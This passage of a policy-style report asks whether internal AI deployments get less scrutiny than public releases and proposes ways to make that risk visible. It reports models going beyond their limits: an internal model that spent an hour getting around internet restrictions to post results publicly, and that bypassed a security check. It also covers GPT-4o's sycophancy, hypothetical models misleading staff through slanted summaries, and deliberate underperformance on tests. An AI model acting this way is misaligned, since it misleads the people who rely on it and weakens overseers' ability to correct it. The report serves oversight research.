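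Whether the advice must be reported depends on why the model gave it. If the model was careless, or had noticed that the executives wanted to save money, there was no critical safety incident. If it left out the evidence in order to weaken the company's checks, the advice could count as the fourth kind of incident, provided the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would then have 15 days from the discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and the four months in which nobody noticed would not count toward that deadline.

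The company makes this judgement itself, usually from weak evidence. The advice would look much the same in both cases, so the decision might depend on whether the model's written reasoning mentioned a wish to avoid the test. A company that preferred not to report could choose the innocent explanation without obviously lying. Either way, the company should mention the matter in its next confidential summary to the state if its assessment of internal risk includes it.

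If New York's definition of an incident follows California's as closely as the rest of its law does, then from January 2027 the state would probably require a report of the deliberate version within 72 hours, while the careless version would again go unreported.

In the EU, neither version fits the Code's list of serious incidents that a signatory must report to the AI Office. The list covers disrupted infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A signatory that concluded its framework no longer worked would have to reassess it and send the AI Office any revised version within five business days. If the company later released another model, its Model Report would have to describe the tests the company had run. The AI Office would then see a test with 40 tasks, but it might not learn that the test once had 200,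 or why the company cut the rest.

The researcher who found the omission might be the best source for anyone outside the company. If she is a covered employee in California and thinks the model deceived the company on purpose, she may have grounds to go to the attorney general. If she thinks the omission was a careless mistake, she can tell her managers, but she may have no violation to report unless the company has also broken its framework.

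## Whether internal use gets less scrutiny than public release

The researcher who found the omission had to go back to the original records, and by then four months had passed. If the company had also sold the model, outsiders could have given it their own documents and checked what it left out. But they couldn't have seen its advice to the executives, so a release might not have exposed the fault sooner.

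Scrutiny depends on how much observers can see and whether they are free to point out faults publicly. Employees may see far more of an internal model than customers see of a public one, but they work for the company that would have to admit the fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. It ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A small number of ChatGPT users then received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

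The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and trial users seemed to like it, but some staff testers thought it felt slightly off. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI gave the automated and trial results more weight than the staff testers' impressions and launched the update.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later concluded that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured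 agreeable answers.

People outside the company noticed quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. He called OpenAI's first explanation, from 29 April, "relatively thin", but compared the much fuller account published on 2 May to a good engineering report on a system failure.

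Accounts differ on how much the testers understood. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If those employees are right, insiders had identified the fault before launch and the company failed to act on it.

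The trial users were members of the public too, and they didn't stop the launch. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the flattering version and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI saw their reactions mainly through ratings and usage figures. After the launch, people could post their chats and compare them. This suggests that the freedom to publish and argue about a model's behaviour mattered at least as much as how many people saw it.

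A single case can show that outsiders are able to expose, within a weekend, a fault that a developer's process has let through, but not how often they do. This case also favours public scrutiny, because anyone can see flattery in a single reply. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. But a summary that omits six failed tests looks fine to a reader who hasn't seen the results.

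The case also does not show that the fault would have survived if only staff had used the model. Without trial users, OpenAI would have had no popularity figures to weigh against the testers' doubts, and the testers might have persuaded the company. But if staff finish more work with an internal model, productivity figures could outweigh a few people's unease in the same way.

### Harm that went unnoticed for months

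The public was much slower to notice a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI restored a version from late March, whose responses it called more balanced. But Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding, so it made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people, without a comparable outcry.

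Some of those people were in serious trouble. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. For some users the effects lasted weeks or months. In August, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional ideas more often.

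By November, the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that a developer can miss a pattern of harm even when its model has hundreds of millions of users. Someone who believes a chatbot has shown them a hidden truth has no reason to report a fault, and often nobody else reads the chat. The cases don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and journalists could have found only some of the people affected.

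During the delay, OpenAI had an early warning in the March emails. Those emails came from users, so even here the public supplied the first evidence. But the company lacked a way to find out how many similar conversations there were.

### What a company can learn about its own staff

A developer can avoid much of this problem with an internal model. It owns the systems, so it can record every conversation, the model's written reasoning and every action the model takes. It also knows who each user is and what they were deciding. If a manager approves a launch after reading a model's summary, the company can retrieve the summary, compare it with the test results and ask her what she would have done without it. It can also ask a colleague to repeat her assessment using only the test results.

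Doing this with the public would be impractical and, without consent, a serious invasion of privacy. Researchers can study volunteers. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that covered more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations from 4,076 people who had agreed to take part. But people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who would not.

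Internal use exposes far fewer people than public release. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. The same share of a staff of 5,000 would be three or four people. A company could speak to each of them and offer help, which no company could do for 560,000 users.

However, patterns are also harder to recognise when a model has few users. If a model badly misled one user in 1,400, a public release would produce hundreds of thousands of cases, and some of the people affected would find each other or reach a journalist. The same rate among a company's staff might produce three or four cases, which could look like unrelated lapses of judgement, especially if they happened in different teams.

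Complete records also help only if someone searches them for the right thing. Anthropic, for example, was late to discover that its models had unintended internet access. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that no systematic framework existed for assessing the risk of a model manipulating employees. A company without a test for such manipulation could miss it in its logs, much as OpenAI missed sycophancy in an update it had tested in several other ways.

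### The long-horizon model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, provides good evidence of monitoring during internal use. It concerns the unreleased model that staff missed so much when the company withdrew it. OpenAI designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a small group of employees used it under monitoring.

Their use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one, OpenAI told the model to post a benchmark's results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It told the user it was doing this, which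 made the behaviour much easier to identify than if it had said nothing.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI had gone several weeks without observing a serious breach.

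A small number of employees therefore exposed a fault that formal tests had missed, roughly as millions of users did with GPT-4o. That is a substantial point in favour of internal use. The company also found the problem while it could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it. However, this account comes from OpenAI, which also evaluated its own fixes. OpenAI doesn't say how long each failure went unnoticed, or whether a person or an automated system noticed it.

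The failures were also the kind that leave traces. OpenAI's new monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, but a slanted summary may bypass neither. When the monitor raises an alarm, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if she judges the alarm false. This is sensible when the user is an engineer who knows what the model should be doing, but it would be a weaker check if the model had already gained her trust.

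Outsiders had seen part of the incident weeks before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was running on the same benchmark. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that record on 14 May, more than nine weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Transformer puts the delay between the incident and the disclosure at ten weeks or more.

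The people who used the post saw the direct result of a model's misbehaviour, but to them it was a useful training method. To recognise it as misbehaviour, they would have needed to know what OpenAI had told the model to do. Outside observers are much less useful when they can see only a model's output and not its instructions.

### Six points of comparison

The table gives a judgement on whether public release ("public") or internal-only deployment ("internal") gets more scrutiny on each point at a typical large developer.

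| Point | Public release | Internal-only deployment | More scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people who see the behaviour | Up to hundreds of millions, each seeing their own chats | A few invited reviewers, if any | Public, clearly |
| Who holds the logs | The developer, while users can keep and share their own chats | The developer, with more detail about each user and decision | Internal for observation, public for independence |
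| Who may publish findings | Anyone | The company, or people it permits | Public, clearly |
| How fast someone notices a pattern | Days for an obvious fault, months for harm to isolated users | Potentially very fast, if someone is looking for it | Depends on the fault |
| Who can force a change | Mainly the company, under pressure from users, press and courts | Mainly the company | Public, modestly |
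| What happens to people who complain | Usually nothing | They may fear for their jobs | Public |

Far more people observe a public model than an internal one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and few of them had any stake in the company's reputation. They also include academics who can run their own experiments. A researcher could give a public model 100 sets of test results with known failures and count how many failures its summaries omit. Nobody outside the developer can do that with an internal model unless the company invites them. Some companies do invite outside reviewers. METR, for example, read unredacted drafts of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, which covered internal use. But a few invited reviewers can replace only a little of the scrutiny that a public model gets from thousands of people who need no invitation.

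An outsider's experiment might still miss how a model behaves with a company's confidential files and a particular executive's calendar. The developer could see this in its internal logs, but outsiders could not. A ChatGPT user who suspects a fault can show her conversation to anyone, whereas an employee's conversation with an internal model will usually contain company secrets, which makes it harder to share. When a government uses a model in classified systems, the developer may not see the logs either, in which case its advantage over outsiders shrinks or disappears.

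The two OpenAI cases differed most in how much choice the company had about when to disclose. In 2025 it had very little, and it explained the GPT-4o fault four days after completing the rollout, when the press was already asking about it. It could choose when to disclose the 2026 GitHub incident, and explained it after at least ten weeks, by which time it had finished its repairs and restored access. There can be good reasons to wait, since describing a security weakness could help an attacker before the company has fixed it. Public users couldn't have explained the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy themselves, because only the company knew how it had changed the training, but their complaints gave it a reason to tell them.

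The opposing case is strongest on speed. Staff testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before any ordinary customer complained, and OpenAI found the long-horizon model's failures with only a few users. If a fault leaves a clear trace in the logs, a developer that looks for it could easily find it before the public does. The public's variety is more useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to look for, provided the people affected can see them. Slow influence on someone's judgement may be hard to trace and invisible to that person, and there is no good evidence that either internal use or public release would reveal it quickly.

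No outsider forced OpenAI to withdraw either model. Users of the public model could complain, cancel their subscriptions or sue, and by November 2025 the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits. An internal model has no customers to do these things. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the California officials who receive confidential reports on internal risk can't compel a company to change anything. It also gave OpenAI credit for logging the long-horizon model's misbehaviour and withdrawing it, though no law required this. The European Commission's newer powers could make a difference, but only for models that the AI Act covers.

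Public pressure doesn't always improve a model, so its advantage here is only modest. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A developer has no such commercial reason to make an internal model flatter people, although it may still want staff to enjoy using it.

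Employees have more to lose by criticizing a chatbot than customers do, since a customer who mocks one online risks almost nothing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff, and some spoke only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The article doesn't report that anyone faced retaliation for doubting the GPT-4o update. Staff can also raise a concern directly with the people who can fix it, as the testers did, while a customer's email may go unread. But a tester whose managers overrule her doubts about an internal model usually has nobody else she can safely tell, unless she has grounds to go to the authorities. In April 2025, the testers' doubts became public within about a week because customers had complained about the same thing.

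## How the risk could be reduced or made visible

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy that might have supported those doubts. Dassanayake and colleagues want developers to present evidence, before staff rely on an internal model, that it won't manipulate them. Companies could also tell outsiders more about internal use, change how executives make decisions, and let more researchers test unreleased models.

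### What a safety case for manipulation would argue

A safety case starts from a specific claim that a critic can attack. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a developer claiming that the chance of its model copying its own weights out of the company is at most one in a million per year. The model could do this by hacking or by talking an employee into helping, and they want a separate part of the argument to cover the second route. That route is easy to leave out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp doesn't consider whether AI could harmfully influence employees.

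A developer can argue that its model cannot manipulate staff, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would not try. Dassanayake and colleagues expect the first argument to fail as models improve, and the second to fail some time later.

The best evidence that a model is unable to manipulate people would come from experiments with human participants. A participant works with the model on an ordinary task, such as drawing a conclusion from a large set of documents. The model also has a secret objective, which it can achieve only if the participant does something questionable, such as revealing a password or making an important decision the way the model wants. The action must be suspicious enough that the model has to manipulate the participant, but not so outrageous that nobody would ever agree.

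The main weakness of this evidence is that a misaligned model might fail on purpose to avoid new restrictions. Researchers can look for this by adding random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse, while one that is hiding it may improve at first because the noise disrupts its deliberate underperformance. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that no such check is reliable yet.

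A developer could instead argue that its model lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as long-term planning or an understanding of what other people believe. This argument is usually weaker, because the list of required skills may be wrong. For example, a model could manipulate staff by leaving failures out of a summary, which takes hardly any planning.

### How many trials the test needs

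As an example of a pass mark, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. If its true success rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, it would fail a single trial with probability 0.999, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 99 per cent confidence, this must be no more than 0.01:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603

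Researchers would therefore need about 4,600 trials of one task with no successful manipulation, or about 6,600 if the model succeeded once. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people for all four of their persuasion experiments. If each trial took half an hour, one task would take 2,300 hours of participants' time, and ten tasks would take 23,000. A looser limit of 1 per cent would need only 459 trials per task.

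The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so a company couldn't save money by putting 46 people through 100 trials each. Suppose one person in 200 always gives in to the model and everyone else always resists. The true success rate is then 0.5 per cent, five times the limit, but there is a 79 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 46 gives in.

Even a model that genuinely passed could still manipulate some employees. If it succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time and tried once with each of 5,000 employees, it would succeed about five times. The developer could not then support a claim that the risk is one in a million per year without also showing that the model rarely tries or that other safeguards would catch it.

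### Safeguards, good behaviour and an outside review

A developer has to test safeguards before arguing that they would work. In the proposed test, one team trains a stand-in model to manipulate people, and participants work with it in a simulated office with the safeguards switched on. The safeguards could include monitoring conversations, having a second AI system question the model's claims, limiting what the model remembers about each user, and training staff to recognise manipulation. Limiting memory could also reduce sycophancy, since the model would have fewer hints about what a user hopes to hear, but it would make the model less useful.

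The results apply to the real company only if the participants are at least as easy to manipulate as its most susceptible employee. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a company may not know who that employee is. Google, for example, presumably did not expect it to be Blake Lemoine. Researchers also can't ethically blackmail or threaten participants, so they would have to test those tactics on other AI systems. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown in experiments that their proposed safeguards work against manipulation.

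Training records and realistic traps, such as a fake employee with access to something useful to the model, could provide evidence that a model would not try to manipulate anyone. But the model may behave well only because it recognises the trap. Dassanayake and colleagues think current evidence of this kind can support a safety case but isn't enough on its own.

This is awkward, because developers may come to depend on such evidence most. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) expects that arguments based on a model's lack of ability will weaken over time, and that arguments about its motives will become the most important. Anthropic's case about decision sabotage in governments already relies mainly on the model having no consistent tendency to attempt it.

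Delaney and colleagues would ask a developer to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, which is more achievable than showing zero risk. For manipulation, this would focus attention on the internal model's extra ability, wider access and weaker filters. They also want a separate argument about malicious insiders, which would cover a manager who uses the company's assistant to mislead his colleagues. Neither proposal deals properly with sycophancy, but the same experiments could measure it if researchers removed the secret objective and counted how often participants approved a flawed launch.

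No developer appears to have published a safety case about manipulation of its own staff. The closest example is Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by six people, working about a day a week for three months. The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

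DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. In reply, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. A misleading summary could work similarly if one executive with enough authority accepted it. The reviewers added that time pressure, over-trust in automated advice and manipulation by the model could weaken human oversight, so a safety case can't assume that people will catch mistakes.

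The review took about four person-months, which is little work for a large developer but a long wait if staff want to use a model next week. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its case and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. If critics punish companies that publish, other companies may keep their safety cases private.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose reports on internal models every 90 days, or whenever internal use changes significantly. They group their questions into four categories, and the answers in each could reveal something about influence on staff.

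| Category | Some of the proposed questions | What the answers could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? | Whether staff rely on abilities that outsiders can't test |
| Usage | What are the models used for, and how long do they work without human direction? | How much of their work people check |
| Safety mitigations | How do the models score on persuasion tests, and can they fool the monitors? | Whether they could sway someone unnoticed |
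| Governance | How many employees have access, how senior are they, and how can they report problems? | Whom the models could influence, and who would hear about it |

To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures for companies to make first: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards exist, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The first could show whether a company monitors for manipulation. But this shorter list omits persuasion scores, the seniority of users and reporting channels, so a company could make all four disclosures and reveal little about who relies on the model.

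The full list covers models used for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, safety testing and maintaining important infrastructure. It sensibly includes public models that staff use for the same work, but it might leave out a model that only advised the chief executive on strategy. A useful extra question would be how many major decisions in the past quarter relied on a model's summary, and in how many of those someone had also read the original records.

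Disclosure could expose trade secrets or reveal to attackers how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and that companies might avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose.

Companies have already adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before making the model widely available to staff. Neither disclosure shows how staff use a model's advice.

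### Changing how people make decisions

Several ordinary management practices could reduce the harm from a model's bad advice, even if the company doesn't know why the model gave it. Some of these practices have more evidence behind them than others.

| Measure | Route it mainly addresses | Main cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data beside the model's summary | Omissions, careless or deliberate | Reading time | No known rule at an AI developer |
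| A written view before seeing the model's | Flattery and one-sided arguments | Time, and perhaps some good advice | Tested with doctors |
| A reviewer who has not used the model | Mistakes that a whole team shares | Expert time, without the model's help | No known rule at an AI developer |
| A record of the model's part in major decisions | Employees who slant summaries, and omissions found later | Privacy and the risk of leaks | Partial, through general logs |
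| Protected reporting channels | Any route, once someone notices | Time spent on false alarms | OpenAI has published a policy |

Showing people the evidence behind an AI's answer, which seems the most obvious remedy, can also lead them to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs only 8 times out of 23.

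The numbers are small, and the AI's mistakes may have been harder to spot in the second group. Still, the AI had chosen the sources, and an executive who sees only the test results that a model cites is in much the same position. She would be better off with a complete list of failed tests, which ordinary software could produce from the records. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A list of six failures is much easier to check than 300 pages of results.

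The executive also needs time to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. If a manager has only ten minutes, postponing the decision until the next day might help as much as better data.

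Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. But *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which deciding first didn't improve doctors' scores. The 70 doctors averaged 85 per cent overall if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI was about as good as the doctors it was helping, or better, so the trial shows that deciding first can lead to worse decisions when the advice is good. It doesn't test how well deciding first protects people when the advice is bad.

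In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The researchers noticed from the transcripts that the answers seemed to influence it anyway. An executive should therefore write down her view of the launch but keep it out of the conversation. Otherwise a sycophantic AI might repeat her view, and she might mistake that for an independent opinion.

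A reviewer who hasn't used the model for a decision can catch mistakes that everyone else has picked up from it. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. A reviewer without the model wouldn't be misled by its wrong advice but would also lose the benefit of its correct advice, so it makes sense to use such a reviewer as an extra check on a few important decisions. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that safety case reviewers list the possible dangers themselves before they read the developer's list.

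Records can show how a bad decision was made, though they can't prevent it. If a manager asks for five drafts and circulates only the most favourable, a record of all five would reveal this. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's commitment to central logs that reveal worrying behaviour. For major decisions, a company would also need to record who read the model's summary and what else they read. Since this could make staff less frank, it seems reasonable to keep the fuller record only for decisions such as launches and changes to safety tests.

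Reporting channels cost little to set up, and an employee should be able to use one to report bad advice without alleging that anyone broke the law, which whistleblower statutes often require. But they only work if somebody notices the bad advice. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest anonymous feedback and interviews to detect changes in attitude across many employees. A company could ask the same questions every few months, such as how long a new model should be tested, and compare teams that use the model heavily with those that don't. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since heavy users may have learned something true, but it would give the company a reason to investigate.

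A company could also measure its staff's over-reliance directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains how Dratsch and colleagues did this in their mammogram experiment. The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and the wrong ones came later. A developer could give managers summaries of old test results, remove the failures from some of them, and count how many managers noticed. This would need far fewer than 4,600 trials, because the aim is to find a common weakness rather than rule out a rare one. The managers would have to agree in advance, and nobody should use the altered summaries for real decisions.

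### Letting more researchers test internal models

Outside researchers could test an internal model for flattery, omissions and attempts to manipulate people, and could publish results that a company might prefer to keep private. They would be much less useful for detecting an employee who slants a summary, because they wouldn't see what happens inside the company. Detecting this would take something closer to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

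Some outsiders already have access, mostly invited specialists. METR has examined internal models at four companies. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

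Wider access would carry risks. A researcher could misuse a model that is good at hacking, or someone could steal the researcher's login. Honest outsiders can also make mistakes, as when one firm's faulty test environment left Claude models connected to the internet.

Many experiments on how models influence people don't require dangerous access to the model. To find out whether a model leaves failed tests out of its summaries, for example, a researcher only needs to send it text and read the replies. The developer could keep its cybersecurity and biology filters on, give the model no internet access or tools, and record every request. Tests of a model's full ability to manipulate people are harder to open to many researchers, because they may need a version that doesn't refuse to do it. Developers could limit these tests to a few trusted reviewers under strict security.

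The developer would still choose who gets access and could withdraw it after an embarrassing result. Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies at least say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in their argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where they can. A company could go further by promising in advance that researchers may publish whatever they find about a model's influence on people, except details that would help an attacker.
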